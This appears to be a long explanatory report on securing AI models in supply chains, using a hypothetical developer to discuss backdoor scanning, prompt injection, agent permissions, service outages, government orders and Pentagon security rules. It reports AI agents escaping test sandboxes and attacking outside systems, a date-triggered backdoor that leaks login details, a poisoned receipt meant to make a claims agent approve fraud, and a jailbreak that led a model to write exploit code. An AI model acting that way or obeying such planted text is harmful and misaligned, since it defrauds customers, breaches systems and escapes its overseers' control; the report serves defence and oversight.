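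Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary questions, then looked for questions on which the two still differed. The trusted model never saw the trigger, so it had not learned the hidden behaviour. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method scored 0.74 for that backdoor and 0.34 for another that responded to a fixed phrase, on a scale where a perfect ranking of suspicious topics scores 1 and a random ranking about 0.01. The result gives investigators places to look, but does not prove that a model has a backdoor. When the team tried Microsoft's approach on one of its own backdoors, it found only weak signs that the model had memorised poisoned training data.

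False alarms from backdoor scanners are also a problem. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner tested on three backdoored and five clean models labelled clean models as suspicious.

A model that passes such tests may still contain a backdoor, because researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they planted themselves, mostly of kinds they knew how to look for. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 2% chance that an update contains a planted backdoor. If the scanner would catch 88% of such backdoors, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If the attacker has chosen a kind that the scanner catches only 10% of the time, the chance is still 1.8%, and the ministry cannot tell which case applies.

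Ordinary quality tests reveal even less. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests and never ran the malicious command on a standard set of clean requests. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, 5,000 random tests have only a 39% chance of including it. Some triggers cannot come up in testing. The agent in *SilentCall* (2026) behaved correctly until the computer's date reached 2026, then leaked login details while doing its normal work. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), it did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and standard safety tests did not detect it. Monitoring the agent's actions did detect the leak, because the agent still had to send the data somewhere.

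### Prompt injection and permissions

An attacker can also take over an agent without altering its model. Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The model receives both its owner's instructions and the file's contents as text and may not tell them apart. A fraudster who disputes a card payment at one of Larkfield's banks could upload a receipt with a line in tiny print telling the agent to approve the claim. Unlike a backdoor, this requires no access to the model or its training data, so any member of the public can try it.

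Hostile text can affect an agent beyond a single conversation if the agent stores it in memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested whether other models could find such text in a document so that a defender could remove it. Detection rates ranged from about 34% for the weakest model to about 99% for the best, and also varied with the kind of attack. Even at 99%, a bank that processes 10,000 hostile documents would miss about 100, and an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it gets through.

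Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when detection fails. An agent should have access only to the files and functions its task requires, and should run only commands on an approved list. If a bank's agent can refund at most $200 per claim and 500 claims a day, it can lose at most $100,000 before staff do their nightly check of the totals. Its losses would have no such cap if it could change those limits or send money to any account. The agent should also be unable to alter backups, because an attacker who controlled it could otherwise destroy both the records and the means of restoring them.

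Agents should need human approval only for the few actions that would be hard to undo, since constant requests make reviewers careless. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked permission systems for agents as the third-highest priority in AI security. One of the paper's co-authors co-founded a company that sells monitoring for agents, but Hu and colleagues independently recommend similar controls. Permissions work against both backdoors and prompt injection, because in either case the agent has to act before it can cause harm.

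Matsuoka found no publicly documented case up to 5 August 2026 of a dormant instruction spreading across many agents and later making them destroy data. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, mostly in laboratories.

### Agents that nobody had tampered with

In 2026, developers' own agents broke into outside systems without any attacker directing them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Anthropic then searched its records and, that same month, reported three break-ins by Claude. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

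Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the versions customers ordinarily use would have had more protection. Anthropic blames weak containment and two faults in the models. They may have dismissed signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was still investigating when it published this account, and planned an independent review by the research organisation METR.

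The company admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. It has since added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the test and alerts a person. It has also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside testers now have to check the isolation before each test, tell the model what is off limits and watch it in real time. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks.

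A customer who has confirmed that nobody altered a model therefore still needs to restrict what it can do.

### A ministry receives an update

Larkfield sends the defence ministry a new version of the forecasting model by courier, on encrypted drives. The ministry has to decide what to check before using it. American lawmakers have asked the Pentagon for security standards proportionate to risk, covering data poisoning and tampering, according to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The ministry can apply the same principle by checking most carefully the forecasts where a mistake would take years to correct.

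| Check | What should stop the update | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint and signature | Any mismatch | Someone altered the model before signing |
| Records of data, fine-tuning and approvals | Missing records, or one person in every role | False or incomplete records |
| Malware scan of all the files | Any malicious code | A change in the weights |
| Backdoor scan | A trigger that works when staff try it | A kind of backdoor the scanner misses |
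| Old and new versions on past data | Unexplained differences | A trigger that past data does not contain |

Larkfield should send the fingerprint by a separate route from the files, so that someone who intercepts the courier cannot replace both. Because the ministry has the files, it can run backdoor scanners that the banks cannot. It should investigate any warning before concluding that the model has a backdoor, since scanners also flag some clean models. The old version is a good baseline for checking the new one, unless both contain the same backdoor.

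For the last check, staff run both versions on three years of maintenance records and compare the forecasts with what the ministry needed. They should repeat some of the tests with the computer's clock set to a date in each of the next five years.

This comparison can detect broad sabotage more easily than narrow sabotage. Suppose 300 parts take more than two years to replace, and the forecast for each is typically wrong by 30%. If the errors are independent, the average error across all 300 should be within about 1.7% of zero. A model that underestimated demand for every part by 5% would therefore stand out, but a 5% underestimate for a single part would be too small to distinguish from normal error. The ministry should have planners make their own forecasts for the few parts that aircraft cannot fly without, and should keep a reserve of those parts.

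The ministry should then run the new version beside the old one for a month, while still basing its orders on the old version's forecasts. The delay does little harm, because the old version still works. An urgent repair to the software that runs the model should not wait a month, because that would leave a known flaw open. Larkfield should therefore deliver software and weights as separate packages, so that the ministry can install the repair quickly without accepting a new model.

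The model should not be able to place orders itself. After approval, the ministry should recalculate the fingerprint every day and store the old version where the new one's administrators cannot change it. If the fingerprints differ, staff should switch back to the old version before asking Larkfield for an explanation.

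## Keeping the service running through outages, attacks and government orders

The defence ministry can go back to the old version of its forecasting model because it keeps a copy. Larkfield's hospitals have no such copy, so if the service stops, staff at a typical hospital would have to sort its 400 daily referrals by hand and could get through only half of them.

For most software, an interruption is an engineering fault that the vendor can compensate customers for. It becomes a security matter when it harms people outside the contract and when someone can gain by causing it. A gang that shuts down a service used by hospitals can demand a larger ransom if the hospitals have no alternative. Some financial regulators have rules for suppliers that banks cannot do without, but a hospital usually has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

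Dependence also makes tampering harder to deal with. Suppose Larkfield finds signs of a backdoor in its model. If the hospitals have another way to sort referrals, Larkfield can turn the model off at once. Otherwise it must either let a possibly altered model keep sorting patients or leave half the referrals unsorted, and it will be tempted to keep the model running while it waits for more evidence.

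### Failures and attacks

A service can stop because something breaks, someone attacks it, the developer ends it or a government orders the developer to end it. Customers need to plan for each cause separately. For example, a second data centre helps during a power cut, but not when a government order covers all of the developer's data centres.

Technical failures can start inside the developer without any attacker, as when an AI agent deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's computer clusters. Faulty software updates are especially troublesome, because a developer that installs the same update everywhere breaks its spare machines too. Larkfield can limit the damage by updating one region at a time and waiting a day between regions.

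An attacker might flood a service with requests, encrypt the systems that run it or damage the data centre. Ransomware has halted health services and fuel pipelines, and in 2022 it led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). An attack on an AI developer could interrupt thousands of organisations at once. Physical attacks are a growing concern because developers and their partners are building very large sites. The United Arab Emirates has agreed a framework with the United States for an AI campus of five gigawatts, which is roughly 30 times the power that a leading training cluster uses today. Gladstone AI has warned that attacks that paralyse a data centre may be cheap. A large site therefore needs its own protection, and the service needs somewhere else to run.

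### When the developer ends access

A developer can also end access for commercial reasons. Cursor, a popular tool for writing software, offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models in the meantime. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

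OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It says that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract with Cursor provided for.

Cursor was well placed to cope. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through a cloud provider. But Truell added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". A smaller company that sent all its traffic to OpenAI would have had 76 days to rebuild its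 product.

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* says the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their answers. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Cursor had to prepare for three months for a cut-off that did not happen, and a customer in its position could not have known whether the preparation was worth the money.

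Developers also routinely retire old models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that 11 December 2026 would be the last day for GPT-5, o3 and several related models on its API, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, any program that still calls GPT-5 gets an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned stop working on the same day. The suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

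Google handles some retirements differently: from 1 December, it redirects requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps working, but its answers may change. That suits a shop's chatbot, but a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases would be better off with an error. Staff would then know to start sorting by hand, whereas after a silent replacement they would be relying on a model that nobody there has tested.

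### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few approved partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company switched off both models for everyone.

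American customers therefore lost access under an order aimed at foreigners, and so did companies that bought the models through cloud providers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses with the models built into their work had to stop mid-task. These businesses usually had no claim under their contracts, because their supplier was obeying the law. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. McCann (2026) puts its suspension at 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, but only for a set of American organisations.

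The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. At the time, the company said that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad way round the safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

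The government did not publish its full technical reasons when it issued the order, so outsiders must rely mainly on the account of Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Other researchers could at least repeat the comparison with weaker models. If Anthropic is right, a customer can lose a model for almost three weeks over a problem that rival models share.

Anthropic's other models kept running, so a customer that had already tested Claude Opus 4.8 for the same job could have switched to it that evening. The law firm Steptoe advised legal practices not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model (*The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*). Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often than before, so careful customers had to test the model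 again before relying on it.

### What 99.9% allows

A supplier that promises 99.9% availability can be out of service for about 8.8 hours a year. A hospital could cope with that, since no more than about 200 referrals would wait even if all 8.8 hours fell in one working day. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted about 456 hours, equal to about 52 years of interruptions at the promised rate. An availability promise is therefore useful evidence about the supplier's engineering, but very little evidence about whether government orders or cancelled contracts will interrupt the service.

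Customers often add a second supplier. If each is down 0.1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together only 0.0001% of the time. Shared weaknesses make joint outages much more common, as the table shows with invented but plausible figures.

| Arrangement | Average time a year with no model |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 8.8 hours |
| Two suppliers with nothing in common | 32 seconds |
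| Two unrelated suppliers, but one attempt in ten to switch fails | 53 minutes |
| Two suppliers on one cloud provider, which causes half of each one's interruptions | 4.4 hours |
| Two suppliers under one government, with a 5% chance each year of a 19-day order covering both | 22.8 hours |

Adding a second supplier that shares the first's cloud provider halves the interruption, whereas adding an unrelated supplier would cut it by a factor of a thousand. The third row is a reason to practise switching, because a reliable switch would save nearly an hour a year, while improving the second supplier from 99.9% to 99.99% would save less than half a minute.

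The average in the last row is misleading if read literally, because in 19 years out of 20 no order comes, and in the other year the customer has no model for 19 days. A hospital should plan for the 19-day outage, during which 3,800 referrals would pile up. A replacement that takes three weeks to test would be ready two days after the original came back. If the hospital had already tested a replacement and could start it within a day, the backlog would be about 200.

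Using two suppliers under different governments would cut the expected downtime from government orders to less than four minutes a year, if each government had the same 5% chance of issuing an order and neither influenced the other. The June 2026 order covered only two models from one company, so a second American supplier would have kept the service running. But a future order could cover more companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems.

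### States that depend on foreign models

The choice of government is hardest for countries that have no frontier developer. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and most other countries rent access. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this has become a national security problem. Frontier models are becoming part of cyber defence, and the US government has shown that it can withdraw them within days, without published criteria and at first without exceptions for allies. Attackers may keep similar tools through stolen accounts or open-weight models, so a country could face AI-assisted attacks after losing the AI it had planned to use against them.

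Dependence on a foreign AI service has been compared with dependence on satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies, because it could not fully trust an assurance that the signal would always be available.

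Few countries could do the same with frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper measures, and describe their cost estimates as rough orders of magnitude.

| Measure | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
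|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
| National control over data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Needs that the world market neglects |
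| Independent testing, and training people to run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the models |

They advise individual organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model stored and run domestically. They also want governments to negotiate. An ally could ask Washington for published criteria for restrictions, consultation before any are imposed, and an exemption for its hospitals and power companies. They think the remaining exposure for a country with Britain's resources is mainly diplomatic.

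The advice to use models from different producing countries is hard to follow, because in practice it means using both American and Chinese models. A report by two House committees proposes banning Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work under federal contracts, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Cursor, which built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. Under such a ban, an organisation that works for the American government might lose its contracts if it used a Chinese model as a backup for Claude. China could also stop releasing its best models, so Woodward and Rogoyski want organisations to store lawfully obtained weights themselves rather than rely on the download site staying open.

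A stored copy of a model's weights is useless without computers large enough to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, so most organisations would use it through a hosting company, which could also fail or receive a government order. The customer also takes on more of the safety work, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

Open-weight models are also weaker at some tasks. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading American models in July 2026. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to control fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 known flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. But the testers had switched off the closed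 models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference. Hacking tests are also a poor measure of how well a model sorts referrals. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive work, such as reading security logs and prioritising repairs, does not need a frontier model.

There is a good case for relying on the strongest supplier alone. Its model makes fewer mistakes in everyday use, which may matter more than two weeks of disruption in 20 years. Each extra supplier also receives the customer's data and gives attackers another company to break into. Developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a commercial reason to fight for their foreign customers. The June order also lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from a single episode, and they published their article as a draft before peer review.

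Much of this disagreement depends on how long an interruption might last. Suppose a country spends $100 million on domestic computing that lasts five years, or $20 million a year, and has a 5% chance each year of losing its foreign model. If the domestic system prevented all the damage, it would be worth its cost when an interruption did more than $400 million of harm. That is about $21 million a day over 19 days, which is a lot for a small country that uses AI mainly for paperwork, but only about $2.2 million a day over six months. The computers could also do useful work the rest of the time.

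A sensible compromise is to use the strongest model every day and keep a weaker one ready for the few tasks that cannot wait. Countries with little money may have better uses for it. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say such a country would get more protection today from basic measures, such as patching software and managing passwords, than from training models.

### Spare capacity, local copies and notice

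Larkfield can reduce interruptions by running its service in several regions, with enough spare capacity between them to cover the loss of any one. With two regions, each must be able to carry the whole load, so Larkfield needs twice as many computers as the load requires. With three regions it needs one and a half times as many, and with five, one and a quarter times as many.

Running the service in more regions saves money on computers but creates more places where a thief could steal the weights. Suppose the computers for the basic load cost $200 million a year and guarding the weights costs $40 million per region.

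| Regions | Computers | Guarding the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400 million | $80 million | $480 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $120 million | $420 million |
| 5 | $250 million | $200 million | $450 million |

Three regions are cheapest here. If guarding each region cost only $10 million, five would be cheaper than three. A developer that strengthens protection of its weights should therefore reconsider how many regions it uses, because the higher cost of guarding each one may make fewer regions the better choice.

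Keeping a copy on the customer's own premises conflicts more sharply with protecting the weights. It would keep a hospital running through a failure at Larkfield or the cloud provider, but copies at 120 hospitals would create 120 more places to steal a model that can write attacks. Encrypting the copy can make the hospital dependent on Larkfield again. If the hospital's chips must get the decryption key from Larkfield at each restart, a power cut during an interruption at Larkfield would stop the local copy too. Storing the key in secure hardware at the hospital fixes this, but then Larkfield cannot withhold the key from someone who has stolen the machine.

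Larkfield can avoid most of this conflict if the local copy is a small model that only sorts referrals. It does not need to match the main model, because it handles only the 200 referrals a day beyond what staff can sort by hand, and the hospital can give it the simplest ones. This works only while the hospital keeps enough people who know how to sort referrals by hand.

The hospital should switch to the small model for a full working day every three months, because a test on a few sample referrals could miss an expired password, a missing connection to the patient records or a shift on which nobody knows the manual procedure. If the backlog grows during the full-day test, the hospital can switch back, which it could not do in a real outage.

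A local copy gives limited protection against a government order. The defence ministry's isolated model would keep running, because Larkfield cannot switch it off. But an order might still forbid Larkfield from repairing or updating it, and a foreign ministry might need a licence to keep using it lawfully. The ministry should decide in advance who would maintain the software if Larkfield could not.

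Notice periods work best for changes the developer itself decides to make. Customers need enough notice to choose a replacement, test it and move. Six months, as OpenAI gave for GPT-5, would suit the hospitals, which need three weeks for testing alone. Six months might be too short for the ministry, since even the Pentagon allowed itself about seven months to move its classified work off Anthropic. The banks can change suppliers in a day and could accept 30 days in exchange for a lower price. Each contract should also set the notice required if Larkfield changes owner, and forbid Larkfield to replace a model without telling the customer.

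Larkfield cannot promise notice of an order that takes effect immediately, but it can promise to tell customers within the hour which models the order covers and to keep running an older model that they have already tested. It could also verify its customers' identities and locations in advance. It would then know which users an order covered and could keep the service running for the rest, which Anthropic could not do with Fable 5.

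## Meeting the security terms of defence and government customers

Larkfield needs to know who its customers are in case a government order covers some of them. A defence department, in turn, checks Larkfield, its staff and each version of the model. Suppose Larkfield, which already supplies one defence ministry, wants to sell its spare-parts model to the US Department of War. The department would use it first on unclassified logistics data and later on a secret network. Larkfield's duties would come from the contract, although several laws determine what the department must include in it.

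### Authorisation for the cloud and the data

Before a US federal agency puts its data on a cloud service, the service normally needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An independent assessor examines the service against a common set of controls, and other agencies can reuse the result. The level of authorisation (Low, Moderate or High) depends on how much harm a breach would do. The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels, which depend on the kind of information the service handles.

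| Impact Level | Information | Example from Larkfield's sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or not very sensitive | A published parts catalogue |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the law or government policy protects | One unit's maintenance schedule |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Stock levels for a whole fleet |
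| 6 and 7 | Classified | Forecasts for a planned operation |

The department has to classify the model's answers as well as its own documents, because an answer that combines individually harmless records may need a higher classification than any of them.

Anthropic received authorisation for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Larkfield could save time by running its model on a cloud that already has these authorisations, because the cloud provider's assessment covers the buildings and much of the network. Larkfield's own software would still need an assessment. An official in the department must then accept the remaining risk and sign an authorisation to operate. Congress has tried to speed up this last step. Section 1521 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law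 on defence policy, requires deadlines for the officials who review cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### Cleared companies and cleared people

For classified work, Larkfield needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company can be trusted with secrets. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor Larkfield, and investigators then look at its owners, directors and foreign investors. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting.

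Employees need their own clearances, which are normally open only to American citizens. Suppose 12 of Larkfield's engineers understand the model well enough to diagnose a fault, and five of them are citizens. If one fails the background check and two leave, only two people can help when the model breaks down on a secret network. Larkfield should train more citizens in that work before it signs the contract, because it cannot quickly clear anyone later.

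### What changes on a classified network

On an isolated network, the department or its contractor holds the logs, and Larkfield cannot see how people use the model. According to the California court's account of Claude Gov, a deployed copy is static. Anthropic has no access to it and cannot patch the weights as it would ordinary software, so it has to supply a new model that replaces the old one completely. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before operational use by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests.

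This arrangement makes tampering harder, since an intruder at Larkfield could not change a copy that is already running, but it also delays repairs. If Larkfield discovers that a hidden instruction in a maintenance record can mislead the model, it can add a filter for its bank customers the same day, while the secret network might have to wait a month for a tested fix. Until then, the department's administrators would have to restrict which records the model reads, so Larkfield has to be able to warn them through a classified channel.

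Responsibility for a failure depends mainly on the contracts. On classified systems, a developer often sells to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government department. The prime contractor answers to the department for the whole system, and the developer answers to the prime contractor for whatever the subcontract promises. American courts sometimes protect a contractor from injury claims if the government approved the design and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. It is unclear how judges would apply this protection to a model whose behaviour nobody can fully specify.

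If a failed forecast grounds ten aircraft, Larkfield may be unable to tell whether the model, the data or an operator was at fault. Its contract should let a security-cleared engineer read the relevant logs after any serious failure. Without that access, Larkfield could have to pay for someone else's mistake, or the department could keep using a faulty model.

### Certifying the contractor

Larkfield's own office network needs a separate check under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for verifying that contractors protect the government information they hold. The Pentagon began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years.

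| CMMC level | What the contractor holds | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 simple safeguards, which the contractor assesses itself |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 requirements, with an outside assessor for many contracts |
| 3 | Controlled information that advanced attackers are likely to want | 24 further requirements and a government assessment |

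If the department sends Larkfield three years of maintenance records so that engineers can adapt the model, the computers holding those records would probably need CMMC Level 2 certification. But CMMC covers only the government's information, so Larkfield could be certified while keeping the model's weights on another network that had never been assessed for CMMC.

### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress dealt with this gap in two sections of the 2026 act. One of them, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), requires the Pentagon to adopt a single security policy for all its AI. The policy must specifically cover attacks on models, including tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and malicious code in model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training. The Pentagon must then review its own practice and report the gaps to Congress, including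 the risks from AI software that staff use without permission.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards that applies to suppliers, with stricter requirements where theft or tampering would do more harm. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, as well as monitoring and incident reporting. The Department of Defense must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks used for intelligence work and military command.

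The framework protects the model's weights, source code and training data, and the methods used to build it, so it covers research secrets. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the system under an agreement with the department, so a cloud provider would have duties too. But it covers only AI that the department acquires, so it would not protect a stronger model that Larkfield had not sold to anyone. The list of risks includes insiders in the department's workforce but not the developer's. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so the department can include the developer's staff, and the convictions and leaks described earlier are a good reason to do so.

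The department must put these requirements into its contract rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or take similar action. As far as feasible, the requirements must extend existing programmes such as CMMC. An assessor who now checks where Larkfield keeps maintenance records could then also have to check where it keeps the model weights. The department must also weigh the benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, and suppliers can use this to argue against the most expensive measures.

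| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Policy under section 1512 | 16 June 2026 |
| Progress update to Congress under section 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report on the department's AI security under section 1512 | 31 August 2026 |
| Framework and contract rules under section 1513 | None |

The missing deadline in the last row is the weakest part of the law, because the department could send its update on time without having written any rules. The update and the report go to congressional committees, and neither section requires the department to publish them. If neither is published, a supplier cannot tell whether the department met the dates. The supplier should ask the contracting officer, the official who can bind the government to a contract, which AI security policy applies and whether the contract includes any terms under section 1513.

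The act for fiscal 2027 has added nothing so far. In mid-November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate and pass it, and the Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Larkfield should not price its contract as if either had become law, but it could include a clause on who pays if the security rules change.

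### Barred models and assessments

Under section 1532, the Pentagon may not use or buy AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research or counter-intelligence. The ban could affect an American supplier that builds its product on a Chinese open-weight model, as Cursor did with one of its models. The supplier would need the department to decide whether the product counts as Chinese. Larkfield trained its model from scratch but still needs the records to prove it.

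Section 1533 creates a team drawn from different parts of the department to write a common method for assessing AI models. The method will include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and a check against the department's ethical principles. At present one office may accept a test that another rejects, so a common method could save suppliers work. The Congressional Research Service also describes two sections for the intelligence agencies. Section 6601 requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, and section 6603 calls for testing standards and covers publicly available models in classified settings. The NSA's guidance may be the most useful to a developer trying to move from SL3 to SL4.

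### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Anthropic had passed most of these checks when the Pentagon decided the company was a security risk. It had cloud authorisations and a Top Secret clearance, and its government customers had praised its model, Claude. The dispute was about what the Pentagon was allowed to do with Claude.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible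 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

Pentagon officials replied that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

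On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notices under two laws, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

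The effects spread beyond the Pentagon, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two laws and two rulings

The designations went to different courts, which is why Anthropic both won and lost.

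| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion of national security systems | Sabotage, unwanted functions, extraction of data and other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
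| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary. She also faulted the procedure because Hegseth never explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and because the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the department's intelligence under secretary. In early March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, the government changed its argument and said Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Judge Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, violating its constitutional rights to free speech and due process. The government conceded that no law had allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial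 dealings with Anthropic.

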